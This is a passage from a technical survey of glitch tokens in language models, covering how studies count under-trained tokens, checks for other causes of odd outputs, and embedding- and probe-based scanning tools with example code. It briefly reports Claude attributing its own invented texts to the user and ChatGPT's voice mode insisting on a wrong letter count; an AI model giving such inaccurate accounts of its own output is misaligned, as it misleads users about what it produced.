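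Checking for low confidence takes little compute, but this first scan misses strings that the model confidently gets wrong. It might well have missed the string that ChatGPT reliably repeated as "distribute", or a word piece that the model always completes to the same word.

Judging an answer by its first token can also count a correct copy as a failure. For " addObserver", one of the predictions counted as wrong was "add", which could have been the start of a correct copy in smaller tokens. Such cases may explain some of the 65 minor failures, but they are less likely to explain the major ones, where the predictions were often unrelated or the interface returned nothing.

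Waligóra also observes that the failing tokens have very flat probability distributions and takes this as a sign that GPT-4 had hardly seen them in training. That may be right, but the method selected tokens whose predictions were uncertain, so flat distributions are to be expected among them.

To see what such a failure does in practice, Waligóra gave GPT-4 a short C program with a function named "atrigesimal" and asked what the program would print. The model correctly answered 42, but in its explanation it called the function by five different names, including "webElementX" and "richTextPanel", so checking only the final answer would have missed the fault.

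These tests date from 2024 or earlier. Tang and colleagues write in *GlitchPatch* that the problem persists in GPT-6 and Claude Opus 5, but they cite a forum post and a user's bug report about endless repetition. Endless repetition can have other causes, so controlled tests of these models would be more convincing.

### Why the counts disagree

Tang, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *One Bad Token Spoils the Barrel*, turned the same three tasks (repeating, spelling and counting characters) into a test called GlitchQuiz. For *GlitchPatch*, an October 2026 preprint about repairing such tokens, several of the same researchers ran the test on every entry in the vocabularies of ten open models. Between 11.9% and 19.5% of each vocabulary failed at least one task, whereas Land and Bartolo typically find 0.1% to 1%.

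| Study | Model | Condition for counting a token | Tokens | Share of vocabulary |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Land and Bartolo | OLMo v1.7 7B | Probability below 1% in all three prompts | 191 | 0.4% |
| Waligóra | GPT-4 | Uncertain first answer, then mostly wrong in ten runs | 413 | 0.4% |
| Rumbelow and Watkins | davinci-instruct-beta and ChatGPT | Both models fail | 374 | 0.7% |
| Li and colleagues | GPT-4 | Any of three tasks fails | at least 1,827 | at least 1.8% |
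| Tang and colleagues | Ten open models | Repetition fails | 3,058 to 23,464 | 6.8–9.6% |
| Tang and colleagues | Ten open models | Any of three tasks fails | 6,240 to 48,287 | 11.9–19.5% |

Li and colleagues' figure is a minimum because it counts only tokens that GPT-3.5 Turbo also failed. It is still almost four times Waligóra's total of 478 for the same vocabulary.

Land and Bartolo usually tested only the most suspicious 2% of a vocabulary, but this explains little of the gap. For OLMo they also tested 49,575 tokens, nearly the whole vocabulary, and confirmed 191. Of these, 175 were among the 993 most suspicious, so testing only the top 2% would have missed 16.

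Their condition for failure is much harder to meet. One of their prompts shows the model 19 correct copies of the token before asking for another. A second asks what the token means after an example that quotes a nonsense word, and a third simply repeats the token several times. For each prompt *j*, the model generates three tokens, and the researchers record the probability *p* of the suspect token *t* at each position *k*. They confirm the token only if

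$$\max_{j,k}\; p_{j,k}(t) < 0.01$$

A token passes if the model succeeds in any one of the nine places. A piece such as "ignty" will probably pass, because 19 copies make another copy a likely continuation. In a single plain request, a token with a probability of 30% fails whenever another token has 40%, even though 30% is 30 times Land and Bartolo's limit of 1%.

Requiring one failure instead of several also makes accidents more likely to count. Suppose a model fails each task by accident on a share *q* of normal tokens, independently of the other tasks. In a vocabulary of *N* tokens, the expected numbers of false failures are

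$$N\left(1-(1-q)^3\right) \quad\text{and}\quad N q^3$$

for tokens that fail any task and tokens that fail all three. With 128,256 tokens and accidents on 1% of them, the first formula gives about 3,800 and the second less than one. Real failures are not independent, so the true difference is smaller, but it runs in the same direction.

The two studies also differ in which tokens they include. Land and Bartolo leave out partial characters and unreachable tokens. Tang and colleagues keep partial characters. If a token cannot be decoded, they expect the model to list and count its bytes, which few models could do even for a token that appeared often in their training data.

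### What the counting task adds

Tang and colleagues recalculated their results with fewer tasks. The shares here follow from the counts they report for five of the ten models:

| Model | Fails repetition | Fails repetition or spelling | Fails any task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.8 27B | 6.8% | 9.5% | 11.9% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 7.8% | 10.5% | 12.4% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 8.3% | 11.3% | 13.8% |
| Gemma 4 E4B | 9.0% | 13.4% | 18.4% |
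| Mistral 7B | 9.6% | 13.8% | 19.5% |

Across the ten models, between 15% and 29% of failing tokens fail only the counting task. Dropping that task therefore lowers the counts noticeably but leaves most of the gap. With repetition alone, the share for Qwen3.8 is still about 18 times the share Land and Bartolo found for OLMo.

Counting seems to depend heavily on the model's ability, whereas repetition depends more on the token. The two Gemma models have the same vocabulary, but E4B is much smaller. It fails repetition on only 8% more tokens than the 31B model, but it fails only the counting task on about twice as many (13,135 against 6,485). The two Llama 3.1 models show a similar pattern.

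The right count depends on what someone wants to know. A developer looking for wasted vocabulary entries needs a strict test such as Land and Bartolo's. The repetition rate of 7% to 10% is more relevant for software that copies isolated codes, names or database fields. It overstates the risk in ordinary sentences, where a piece like "ignty" nearly always appears as part of a whole word. Failures at spelling and counting matter mainly for tasks that work with individual characters, such as checking the length of an identifier.

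## Ruling out other causes of a strange answer

A failed repetition test doesn't show why the model failed, and many strings that people report as glitch tokens have never been tested this way. The checks below distinguish the main causes, with the easiest check first.

| Check | Result | Likely cause | Case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swap the string for an ordinary word | The ordinary word fails too | A fault in the service | ChatGPT, February 2024 |
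| Read the stop reason that the service returns | "Refusal" | A content filter | "Maintenance Log 447" |
| Encode the string | It becomes a control token | The software treats it as a command | GPT-2's end-of-text marker |
| Ask for an exact copy, in quotation marks | The copy is right, but the model miscounts the letters | Weak tracking of letters | "seventeen" |
| Ask for an exact copy, in quotation marks | The copy is right, but the string sent alone produces an odd text | A prompt that looks unfinished | "see the below —" |
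| Put a space between the characters | The failure disappears, and a token held part of a character | An unfamiliar pair of partial characters | "ट能" |
| All of the above | None of these results | Possibly an under-trained token | " SolidGoldMagikarp" |

### Faults and filters around the model

On 20 February 2024, ChatGPT began to produce word sequences that made no sense. OpenAI's *Unexpected responses from ChatGPT* (2024) traces them to an update that made the program choose slightly wrong token numbers on some hardware, not to any particular string. Someone who had just typed an odd username could easily have blamed the username. Replacing it with an ordinary word in the same prompt would have revealed the mistake, because the output would still have been nonsense.

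Filters are harder to recognise because they can react to a very specific string. *I sent Claude Opus 5 “- – -” and it wrote me 5k tokens about a cartographer*, a blog post by Austin's Nerdy Things (2026), describes an example from an Anthropic model. The heading "# Maintenance Log 447: The Cartographer of" produced no usable answer in any of twelve attempts. Without the number, or with "Blacksmith" in place of "Cartographer", the model answered every time. The service returned "refusal" as the reason for stopping, which suggests a filter, although the pattern resembles that of a glitch token. In some cases the service had counted 45 to 70 tokens of output but withheld nearly all of the text.

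### Control tokens typed as text

Developers add control tokens to a vocabulary to mark such things as the end of a document or the start of a user's message. GPT-2's end-of-text marker, for example, has ID 50256. Its written form is a short string of letters and punctuation that anyone can type, and whether the typed string is treated as the control token depends on the software.

By default, Hugging Face's transformers library converts the typed marker into ID 50256, so the model receives the same signal as at the end of a document. OpenAI's tiktoken library raises an error by default, but programmers can set it to accept the marker as a control token or to split it into ordinary pieces, as it would any other text.

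A model that stops or changes the subject after an end-of-text marker may have learned the token very well, as a sign that the text is over. Encoding the string and comparing the result with the control tokens in the tokeniser's configuration file shows whether the string is being read as one. With a hosted model, adding a space inside the marker usually turns it into ordinary text. If the altered version comes back intact and the exact one disappears, the software is the first thing to suspect. The marker can also enter the input without anyone typing it. StarCoder2's tokeniser, for example, replaces a particular byte with its end-of-text marker.

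### Miscounted letters

*ChatGPT Straight Up Tries to Gaslight User After Being Confronted* (Landymore, 2026) describes a video in which ChatGPT's voice mode wrongly claims that "seventeen" has three e's. It spells the word correctly, letter by letter, but still insists on three. The model could produce the word and its letters, so the error was in counting them.

The clip is not evidence about OpenAI's newest model either, although the chatbot's output identified it as GPT-6. According to Landymore, an OpenAI employee replied that voice mode was running an older model, GPT-Live-1, which can pass questions to a stronger model but had not done so.

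Small open models can be very bad at this. *From Early Encoding to Late Suppression* (2026) reports that models including Llama 3.2, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2 scored close to the 33% expected from guessing. The Gemma and Qwen models nearly always gave the same number, usually 1, while the Llama models spread their answers almost evenly.

Newer and larger models do better on a related task, counting all the characters in a string. *SyntaxBench* (Larni, Nahed and colleagues, 2026) tested open models with 2 to 32 billion parameters. With four worked examples in the prompt, the smallest Qwen3.5 model was 69.8% accurate, and the two larger ones were 88.0% and 95.8% accurate.

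Tokenisation still matters. Without worked examples or a reasoning step, accuracy fell from 97.7% on English words of one token to 46.2% on those of six or more. Part of that drop probably comes from length alone, since longer words need more tokens. The same study controls for length by comparing English words with random strings of the same lengths, which split into shorter tokens (about 1.9 characters each, against 3.2 for English). Across all tasks, Larni and colleagues found a significant difference in 25 of 197 comparisons, and the random strings were easier in 23 of them. English words were therefore sometimes harder, as one would expect if models have trouble identifying the letters inside long tokens.

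Length can also make a counting test misleading. In the first version of the test in *Character Information in Language Models* (2026), long words tended to have high counts, because a letter is more likely to occur three times in a long word. Only 2 of 16 models beat a baseline that used clues such as length. After the researchers matched the words for length and number of repeated letters, and balanced the choice of letter, 14 beat it. So the models have some information about letter counts, but a poorly chosen set of test words can hide it.

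The best-known example, counting the r's in "strawberry", is now a poor test. Leading models answer the direct question correctly, but *Spelling Bee Embeddings for Language Modeling* (2026) shows screenshots from November 2025 in which ChatGPT 5 and Claude 4.5 get variations of it wrong. The paper suggests that developers trained recent models on the original question. The screenshots are hand-picked failures, so they don't show how often the models miscount, and the measurements above don't cover the largest closed models.

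To test for this cause, one can ask the model to copy the word, then spell it with hyphens between the letters, then count the letters. If the copy is correct and the errors begin at the spelling or counting step, the token itself is probably fine. A suitable control is another word of about the same length that splits into the same number of tokens.

### Partial characters in unusual pairs

A byte-level tokeniser can split a character in two and attach the second part to the next character. In *Improbable Bigrams Expose Vulnerabilities of Incomplete Tokens in Byte-Level Tokenizers*, Jang, Lee and colleagues (2024) looked for phrases in which this split causes failures even though both tokens seem well trained.

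One of their examples is "ट能", a Hindi letter followed by a Chinese character. Each takes three bytes. The tokeniser splits the six bytes like this:

| Token | Bytes | Content |
|---|---|---|
| First | E0 A4 | The first two bytes of "ट" |
| Second | 9F E8 83 BD | The last byte of "ट" and all of "能" |

Neither token forms valid text without the other. When the researchers asked Qwen2.5 what the phrase meant, it responded about "�능", which has a broken symbol and a Korean syllable in place of the original characters.

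To find such phrases, they paired tokens whose loose bytes combine into a character and checked that the tokeniser produced each pair. They kept pairs that mix writing systems, because these are unlikely to occur in training text. They ranked each vocabulary's tokens by Land and Bartolo's embedding measures and used only the better-trained half. They then tried four prompts to get each model to repeat each phrase, and counted a phrase as a failure only if all four attempts failed.

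The comparison used pairs of whole tokens with similar ranks. In a second experiment, the models received the original phrases again, but split at character boundaries, so that "ट" and "能" no longer shared a token.

| Model | Partial-character pairs that failed | Whole-token pairs that failed | Original phrases that failed when split between characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 48% | 0% | 5% |
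| EXAONE 3.0 7.8B | 77% | 20% | 50% |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 33% | 0% | 12% |
| Mistral Nemo | 73% | 1% | 1% |
| Command R | 49% | 8% | 55% |

Each figure covers 100 phrases, except for Mistral Nemo, which had 71. The researchers matched the whole-token pairs for training but apparently not for their mixture of writing systems, so those phrases may have been easier. The last column is the most informative because the second experiment keeps the phrase the same and changes only the split. Four of the five models did better with the new split, even though it gives them more tokens to copy, in a sequence their tokenisers would never produce.

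Command R is the exception, and Jang and colleagues could not explain it. Most of the phrases tested on it combined Hebrew and Korean, but that combination is probably not the reason, because the new split reduced the failures from 32 to 20 when they tried 38 such phrases on Llama 3.1.

A token in the upper half of a ranking wasn't necessarily common in training. But severely under-trained tokens usually make up less than 1% of a vocabulary, so few of them should rank that high. More plausibly, the model had seen each token with only a narrow range of neighbours and could not interpret it beside a new one.

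These failures look as if an under-trained token caused them, because changing the split often fixes them. The bytes E0 A4 also begin many other Hindi letters, so a tester can check by asking the model to copy a familiar Hindi word whose split includes the same token. If the model copies that word, it has learned to use the token, and under-training doesn't explain the failure.

A "�" in an answer may also be a display fault. *Byte-level Tokenizers Unavoidably Enable LLMs to Generate Ill-formed UTF-8* proves that converting tokens to text one at a time can give a different result from converting them together. An interface that shows each token as it arrives can therefore break a character that the model wrote correctly. Decoding all the output IDs together will show whether this happened.

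### Prompts that look unfinished

In late July 2026, users found that the message "see the below —", with nothing after it, made Claude Opus 5 write texts they hadn't requested. *Opus 5 Glitch Text*, a post on LessWrong, describes invented user messages, stories and mathematical proofs. According to the post, the model treats the message as an unfinished text and continues it, as language models do before developers train them to act as assistants. When asked about these texts, Claude consistently attributed them to the user.

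Nothing in these reports suggests an under-trained token. "See", "the" and "below" are among the most common words in English, and the model clearly used their meaning. It wrote a story when the message mentioned a story below, and a proof when the message mentioned a proof. It would be unlikely to respond so aptly if it could not interpret the tokens.

Austin's Nerdy Things measured responses to a related trigger, a message that consists only of punctuation. In Markdown, a simple way to format text, three hyphens make a dividing line and "##" begins a heading. Both often led Opus 5 to write whole documents, with average lengths of 1,326 and 1,849 tokens. When sent two hyphens, which have no such function, the model correctly replied that the message looked empty.

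The surrounding instructions also affected the answer. With no instructions, three hyphens produced a document in 7 to 10 of 12 attempts. With one line explaining that the model was chatting with a user, they produced one in none of 24. That line would not fix a poor embedding, but it could stop a model from treating a message as a document.

The blog also considered a fault in the template, the hidden text that marks where each message starts and ends. When it sent a document header that stopped at the word "post", the answers began with "_id" or "_title", completing the word as "post_id" or "post_title". The blog concluded that no template could be responsible, because the answers depended on the exact characters of the message. That doesn't quite follow, since a template that left out the end-of-message marker would also make the model likely to continue the user's text. A test with a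 plain sentence that broke off at "The quick brown fo" is better evidence against a template fault, because Opus 5 pointed out in all twelve attempts that the message seemed cut off. If the marker were always missing, the model should often have continued that sentence too.

Claude itself ran these tests and drafted the analysis. Most of the comparisons rest on a dozen calls, so the rates are rough. In replies to the LessWrong post, one user saw the effect about 70% of the time, while another failed to trigger it more than 30 times on Anthropic's website and then succeeded through the API. *What Claude Saw Below*, a longer account by a researcher, says that the effect became hard to trigger in Opus 5 after 2 August and that Anthropic had made no public comment.

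A simple check is to send the model a complete request, such as asking it to copy the quoted string "see the below —" exactly. A correct copy would rule out the tokens as the cause. In *GlitchPatch*, Tang and colleagues cite the LessWrong post as evidence that glitch tokens persist in current models, but the post reports none of the three tests they use to define a glitch token.

### The repetition loop in GPT-6

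Their evidence for GPT-6 is a bug report on OpenAI's developer forum. Its title describes an "infinite token repetition loop" but doesn't mention a string that triggered it. Older OpenAI models sometimes repeated themselves endlessly when given an under-trained token, so one could be the cause here, but loops are also common without one.

In April 2026, a programmer reported in *"are" you chewing my tokens?* that Claude Opus 4.6 had filled about a thousand tokens of its reasoning with the word "are". Someone replied that this was a known issue that had also affected other models. In *Kimi K2.6 Enters Infinite Repetition Loop (Spamming "!") when thinking*, a user described a model that repeated an exclamation mark until it reached its token limit. Neither "are" nor "!" is likely to be rare in training text.

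The token that a model repeats may be unrelated to what started the loop. A useful report would include the full prompt and show that the loop recurs when someone sends the prompt again, but not when they remove one particular string.

### What would establish an under-trained token in a closed model

A convincing case needs three findings together: the string is a single token, the failure disappears when the split changes, and similar strings succeed.

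If the developer has published the model's tokeniser, checking how many tokens a string becomes takes a few seconds. Otherwise, many services report how many tokens a prompt contained. If adding 100 copies of " goldfan" raises that count by 100, each copy is one token, and if the count rises by 300, each is three. This works only if the reported count comes from the model's real tokeniser.

*Privacy Side Channels in Machine Learning Systems* (2023) describes a way to test whether a string is a single token without a token count. Suppose a model can take in *N* tokens and the service silently drops the beginning of longer prompts. The tester writes "My favorite color is red", adds the suspect string 3*N*/4 times and asks for the colour. If the string is one token, everything fits and the model can answer "red". If it is two, the copies take up 3*N*/2 tokens and push the colour out. The researchers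 recovered entries from GPT-2's vocabulary this way, including "SolidGoldMagikarp". The method would be expensive with a model that accepts a million tokens, and it fails if the service rejects long prompts.

Changing the split alone is harder for someone who can only send the model text, because altering the spacing, punctuation or capitals also changes the string. In an example from Tang and colleagues, a model took "fortawesome" for a fort-building game but correctly linked "fort awesome" to an icon library. The added space changes the tokens but also makes the words easier to recognise.

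A tester should try several ways of splitting a token before concluding that it is not the cause of a failure. Working with open models, Tang and colleagues replaced failing tokens with the two parts that BPE had joined to make them. On three models this fixed 38% to 44% of the failures, while choosing the best split for each token fixed 85% to 89%.

As in any repetition test, the similar strings serve as controls, but some of them should also be single tokens, such as other usernames with their own entries in the vocabulary.

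Even these three findings don't prove that the token was rare in training, since a common word piece such as "ignty" could meet all three. An answer with no connection to the string points more strongly to an under-trained token. For a closed model, only the developer can confirm this, by counting how often the token occurred in the training text.

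## Scanning a whole vocabulary for suspect tokens

When one string fails, other entries in the vocabulary may fail too. Testing them all, as Tang and colleagues did, takes hundreds of thousands of model answers for a large vocabulary, and it doesn't separate under-trained tokens from those that fail for other reasons. Checking the embedding tables is faster and more specific, because the rows for tokens absent from the training data differ from the rest in ways that a short program can measure.

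### Land and Bartolo's procedure

Land and Bartolo first set aside unreachable tokens and partial characters because these are hard to put into a prompt. Their program also lists special tokens separately, recognising them by the angle or square brackets around their names.

The program then ranks the remaining tokens by how suspicious their embeddings look. For a model with separate input and output tables, the measure is the length of the input embedding, also called its L2 norm:

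$$\lVert e \rVert = \sqrt{e_1^2 + e_2^2 + \dots + e_n^2}$$

Embeddings usually start out short, and weight decay shrinks those of absent tokens further, so the shortest rows are the most suspicious.

With tied embeddings, output updates change the row as well, so its length is a poor guide. Its direction is more useful, because training pushes the output embeddings of absent tokens the same way. Land and Bartolo choose a reference set *R* of tokens that almost certainly never occurred in training and average their output embeddings:

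$$u_{\text{ref}} = \frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{i \in R} u_i$$

They then calculate each token's cosine distance from this average:

$$d_i = 1 - \frac{u_i \cdot u_{\text{ref}}}{\lVert u_i \rVert \, \lVert u_{\text{ref}} \rVert}$$

The distance is 0 if the two vectors point the same way, 1 if they are at right angles and 2 if they point in opposite directions. Possible reference tokens include the bytes that UTF-8 never uses, numbered placeholders that developers reserve for later, and spare rows beyond the end of the vocabulary.

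As an invented example in two dimensions, suppose two placeholders have the output embeddings (−5, −3) and (−3, −3). Their average is (−4, −3), which has length 5. Four other tokens then compare with it like this:

| Token | Output embedding | Product with average | Length | Cosine distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| " goldfa" | (−8, −6) | 50 | 10 | 1 − 50/50 = 0 |
| " goldfan" | (−3, −4) | 24 | 5 | 1 − 24/25 = 0.04 |
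| " gold" | (3, −4) | 0 | 5 | 1 − 0/25 = 1 |
| " old" | (4, 3) | −25 | 5 | 1 + 25/25 = 2 |

The suspect tokens are " goldfa" and " goldfan". Cosine distance ignores length, so it ranks " goldfa" first even though that token's embedding is twice as long as the average. Straight-line distance would rank " goldfan" first, at 1.4, and " goldfa" second, at 5.

The last step is to run the three repetitive prompts described earlier on the most suspicious 2% of tokens, with the same 1% limit for confirming a token.

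For a model with separate tables, the ranking takes only a few lines of code:

```python
from transformers import AutoModelForCausalLM, AutoTokenizer

name = "model-name"  # any open model with separate tables
tok = AutoTokenizer.from_pretrained(name)
model = AutoModelForCausalLM.from_pretrained(name)

table = model.get_input_embeddings().weight.detach()[:len(tok)]
lengths = table.float().norm(dim=1)
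for i in lengths.argsort()[:50].tolist():
    print(i, repr(tok.convert_ids_to_tokens(i)), round(lengths[i].item(), 3))
```

This prints the 50 shortest entries without filtering them, so unused bytes and special tokens will probably appear near the top.

More elaborate measures gain little. The embeddings in Gemma's tied table all point in similar directions, which might hide the differences that matter, so Land and Bartolo tried subtracting the average embedding or removing the main direction of variation before applying the measure. For Gemma 2B, subtracting the average raised the number of confirmed tokens from 3,161 to 3,310, while removing the main direction lowered it to 2,889. For GPT-2 Medium, every version of the measure led to 49 confirmed tokens.

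### Validation on OLMo

Land and Bartolo could check the ranking on OLMo v1.7 because they had its token counts. The rarest tokens have the most abnormal embeddings, but the correlation also holds for common tokens, across about ten orders of magnitude. A token's embedding therefore gives a rough idea of its frequency anywhere in the vocabulary.

The full test of OLMo described earlier shows how strongly the ranking concentrates the failures:

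| Group | Tokens tested | Confirmed | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most suspicious 2% | 993 | 175 | 17.6% |
| All others | 48,582 | 16 | 0.03% |

The top 2% of the ranking contains 92% of the confirmed tokens, whereas a random 2% would have contained about four. A tester could therefore find most of them with a fiftieth of the prompts. The very top of the ranking had no false alarms. Land and Bartolo's overview of all their models gives 178 confirmed tokens for OLMo instead of 175, but the count varies by about that much between measures.

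The 2% cutoff suits OLMo because under-trained tokens make up 0.4% of its vocabulary. It may be too low for other models. In Qwen1.5 32B, 2,450 of the 2,966 tokens tested (83%) failed, as did 3,161 of 5,117 (62%) in Gemma 2B. When most of the tested tokens fail, there are probably more under-trained tokens past the cutoff, so it makes sense to continue down the ranking until failures become rare.

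The scans also found tokens that few people would think of testing by hand. In GPT-2, the tab and the carriage return (a character that marks the end of a line in some files) both appear untrained. Land and Bartolo suspect that OpenAI cleaned its training text differently from the text users typed. Many of the under-trained tokens in Mistral's models are punctuation followed by a carriage return. Gemma's under-trained tokens include German words spelled with "ſ", an archaic form of "s", and translations of "stock photos" into several languages.

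### When the ranking misleads

Embedding length identifies suspect tokens only if training leaves absent tokens with short rows. Of the exceptions described earlier, the first version of OLMo requires the output measure instead. Land and Bartolo found that the unused rows in GPT-NeoX and Pythia are short enough for embedding length to work. Developers often don't document their weight decay settings, so a tester should plot all the lengths before trusting the ranking. In models with under-trained tokens, the plot usually has a separate peak near zero.

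The output measure depends on reference tokens that someone has to choose by hand, and an obvious choice can be wrong. Land and Bartolo found that many special tokens meant for purposes that should never come up in training, such as hiding a word from the model, appear to have been trained anyway. This is probably because programmers write the tokens' names in code and guides, and some tokenisers convert the written name into the token itself. Including trained tokens in the reference set would pull the average away from the direction of absent ones. Bytes that UTF-8 never uses are safer, provided the vocabulary contains them.

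A row can also look unusual because of when the developers added it. Rakuten 7B extends the vocabulary of an existing model with Japanese tokens and continues that model's training. The added tokens form a separate cluster in the ranking, although only a few of them are under-trained.

A model with a strong bias towards English may fail the confirmation prompts on a well-trained token because it translates the foreign word every time instead of repeating it. In such cases, Land and Bartolo consider the embedding a better guide than the model's answer.

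### GlitchHunter

Other researchers search for tokens that fail a behavioural test, whatever the cause. Li and colleagues noticed that such tokens tend to lie close together in the embedding space, and they built a program called GlitchHunter to make use of this. It works in rounds:

1. Link every token to its 50 nearest neighbours.
2. Group strongly linked tokens into clusters with the Leiden algorithm, a standard method for finding communities in a network.
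3. Test 5% of the tokens in each cluster.
4. Keep the clusters where enough of the sample fails, and repeat the process with only those tokens until no more drop out.

The strength of a link depends on the distance *d* between the two tokens:

$$w = \exp\left(-\frac{\max(0,\, d-\rho)}{\sigma}\right)$$

Here ρ is the distance to the token's nearest neighbour, so the link to that neighbour has the full strength of 1. The other links weaken with distance at a rate set by σ, which the program adjusts to how closely packed the nearby tokens are.

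On eight models, GlitchHunter cut the average search time from about six hours to under an hour and a half. Li and colleagues report that it found an average of 63.2% of the tokens that fail their tests (its recall). That figure is uncertain because of a problem with one of their baselines, which selects half of the vocabulary at random. This should find half of the failing tokens on average, but the reported recall for the two GPT-2 models is only 39%. Either the random samples or the total number of failing tokens must be wrong.

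### GlitchProber

Failing tokens also produce different values in the layers between input and output. Zhang and colleagues found that attention weights and activations, the numbers that the intermediate layers compute, differ between tokens that a model repeats and tokens that it doesn't. Their program GlitchProber trains a classifier on these weights and activations.

The program first prompts the model to repeat each token in a random 10% of the vocabulary, and labels each token as normal or failing. For each prompt, it records the attention weights and activations in selected layers, such as layers 19 to 28 of the 32 in Llama 2 7B. It compresses these to 75 numbers per token and trains a classifier to separate the two groups. The classifier then sorts the other 90% of the vocabulary. This needs only one pass through the model per token, whereas a full answer takes about twenty. Finally,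 the program runs the repetition prompt on every token the classifier marked as failing, and drops the ones the model repeats correctly.

GlitchProber's reported precision is 100%, meaning that none of the tokens it returns is a false alarm. This follows from the design, since the last step removes every token that passes, and the same prompt defines what counts as failing. Its average recall on five models was 64.5%. A common way to combine the two figures is the F1 score:

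$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

Perfect precision and a recall of 64.5% give an F1 score of 0.78, which matches the main results. The paper's abstract gives 0.86, which would need a recall of about 75%. On Llama 2, the program reached that level when it tested 30% of the vocabulary at the start instead of 10%, so the higher score may come from runs with a larger sample. Without the final check, the average score fell from 0.86 to about 0.52, so the classifier alone wrongly flags many tokens.

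GlitchProber's scan took about an hour and a half per model, compared with almost 27 hours for testing every token. But the full test used three tasks and GlitchProber uses only one, so the classifier accounts for only part of the difference.

### GlitchMiner

In *GlitchMiner*, Wu, Gao and colleagues (2024) look for tokens that make the model's next-token prediction uncertain. They prompt the model to repeat a token and supply the start of the answer, so that the next token should be the copy. They measure uncertainty by entropy over the whole vocabulary. Waligóra's scan of GPT-4 also used entropy, but only over the five most likely tokens.

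To decide which tokens to test first, the program estimates their entropy from that of a nearby token. It calculates the entropy *H* for a starting token with embedding *e*₀, and the gradient *g*, which shows how the entropy would change if the embedding moved slightly. The estimate for a neighbour with embedding *e* is

$$\hat{H}(e) = H(e_0) + g \cdot (e - e_0)$$

Suppose the starting token has an entropy of 2 and a gradient of (0.5, −1). A neighbour that differs from it by (0.4, −0.2) has an estimated entropy of 2 + 0.2 + 0.2 = 2.4. A neighbour that differs by (−0.2, 0.3) has an estimated entropy of 2 − 0.1 − 0.3 = 1.6, so the program would test the first neighbour before the second.

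In each round, the program makes this estimate for the 32 nearest untested tokens, tests the eight with the highest values, and continues from the one with the highest true entropy. The estimate is accurate only over short distances, and larger neighbourhoods generally led to fewer finds. Because the program tests every token it selects, a token that the model confidently gets wrong still counts as a find, though the search may reach it late.

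Wu and colleagues compared the methods by how many failing tokens each found among its first 1,000 candidates. These are some of their results:

| Model | GlitchHunter | Land and Bartolo | GlitchMiner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 25 | 664 | 568 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 75 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Llama 2 7B | 61 | 100 | 319 |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 6 | 110 | 219 |
| Average of ten models | 41 | 554 | 612 |

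GlitchMiner's average lead over the embedding ranking is about 10%, and more than half of it comes from Llama 2 and Mistral 7B. These two models have small vocabularies and few severely under-trained tokens; Land and Bartolo confirmed only 20 and 53, respectively, in the basic versions. After finding those, an embedding ranking has little left to find, while a search for uncertain predictions can still find tokens that fail for other reasons. So the results show that GlitchMiner is good at finding repetition failures, but not that it is better at finding under-trained tokens.

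GlitchHunter's low score may be partly due to how the methods were compared. Its first round samples 5% of the vocabulary, or about 6,400 tokens for Llama 3.1. If those samples count as candidates, the first 1,000 come before the search has narrowed. Consistent with this, its average total roughly doubled, from 41 to 93, when Wu and colleagues allowed 2,000 candidates.

Wu, Gao and colleagues' version for the AAAI conference on artificial intelligence (2026) claims that GlitchMiner consistently outperforms existing methods. In the 2024 figures, however, Land and Bartolo's ranking found more failing tokens than GlitchMiner among the first 1,000 candidates for Llama 3.1 and among the first 2,000 for Qwen2.5.

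### Comparing the methods

Each method was scored against its own definition of a hit:

| Method | What it searches | Access needed | What counts as a hit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land and Bartolo | Length or direction of embeddings | Embedding tables and output probabilities | Probability below 1% in all three repetitive prompts |
| GlitchHunter | Clusters of neighbouring embeddings | Input embeddings and answers | Failure in repetition, spelling or counting |
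| GlitchProber | Attention weights and activations | All intermediate layers | Failure in one repetition prompt |
| GlitchMiner | Tokens with uncertain predictions | Embeddings, gradients and output probabilities | Wrong prediction in all three repetition prompts |

These definitions select very different sets of tokens, so a recall of 64% for one method and 92% for another doesn't show which is better. A method's score can also change greatly between studies. GlitchHunter's average recall was 63.2% in Li and colleagues' own evaluation, but 26.5% when Zhang and colleagues ran it on a different set of models with their own definition.

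The embedding ranking is the best place to start when looking for wasted vocabulary entries, because it needs no labelled examples and far less computation than prompting the model. GlitchHunter and GlitchProber are less suited to finding every token that a model fails to repeat, because each misses more than a third by its own reported figures. If the model is small enough, testing the whole vocabulary is slower but more complete.

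### What the embeddings of gpt-oss reveal

The weights of gpt-oss are public and its tokeniser extends GPT-4o's, so researchers can use its embeddings to look indirectly for suspect tokens in OpenAI's private models.

About 936 of its embeddings are very short, with lengths around 2. Nearly all belong to reserved special tokens or to single bytes, including the eleven from F5 to FF, which never occur in UTF-8. The method predicts this because ordinary text can't contain these entries. The group also includes an odd sequence of five bytes, which may come from a document that mixed two ways of storing Chinese. If so, it spells "border gate".

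The longest embeddings are harder to explain. Among English tokens, they include common words and words typical of reasoning or code, such as " accordingly" (246.7), " code" (243.7) and "The" (233.2). The token "ocode" is also near the top (235.1), probably because the tokeniser splits " pseudocode" into " pseud" and "ocode". The longest in other scripts include Chinese gambling and pornography slogans and pieces of Abkhaz, a language of the Caucasus. Their lengths are about 195 to 214, not far below those of the English words. If these tokens had been absent from training, weight decay should have shrunk their embeddings, as it did those of the unused bytes. A scan of the shortest 2% of the vocabulary, about 4,000 entries, would miss them.

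Yet OpenAI's models have trouble with these strings. In a 2025 test, GPT-5 was asked to repeat the Abkhaz word for "population" and answered with a Malayalam word that apparently means "people". Tang and colleagues cite this analysis as evidence that GPT-5 still has glitch tokens. Unlike the bug report they cite for GPT-6, the analysis includes a failed repetition of a known string. The two words are close in meaning, so the model had probably learned something about the Abkhaz word but could not reproduce it.

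The same analyst then took Chinese tokens with the longest embeddings and asked five OpenAI models to translate each one and name its language, four times per model. Of the 49 tokens in the published results, GPT-5 got 18 right every time and 19 wrong every time. Claude 4 made no mistakes, but this shows only that the phrases can be translated, because Claude has a different tokeniser, which may well split them into ordinary pieces.

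The correct answers are good evidence that those tokens appeared in the model's training data, because a model cannot work out a token's meaning from its ID alone. Wrong answers are weaker evidence that a token was absent, since it may have appeared too few times for the model to learn its meaning. The results fit the earlier finding that GPT-4o could repeat only about half of the polluted tokens in its vocabulary.

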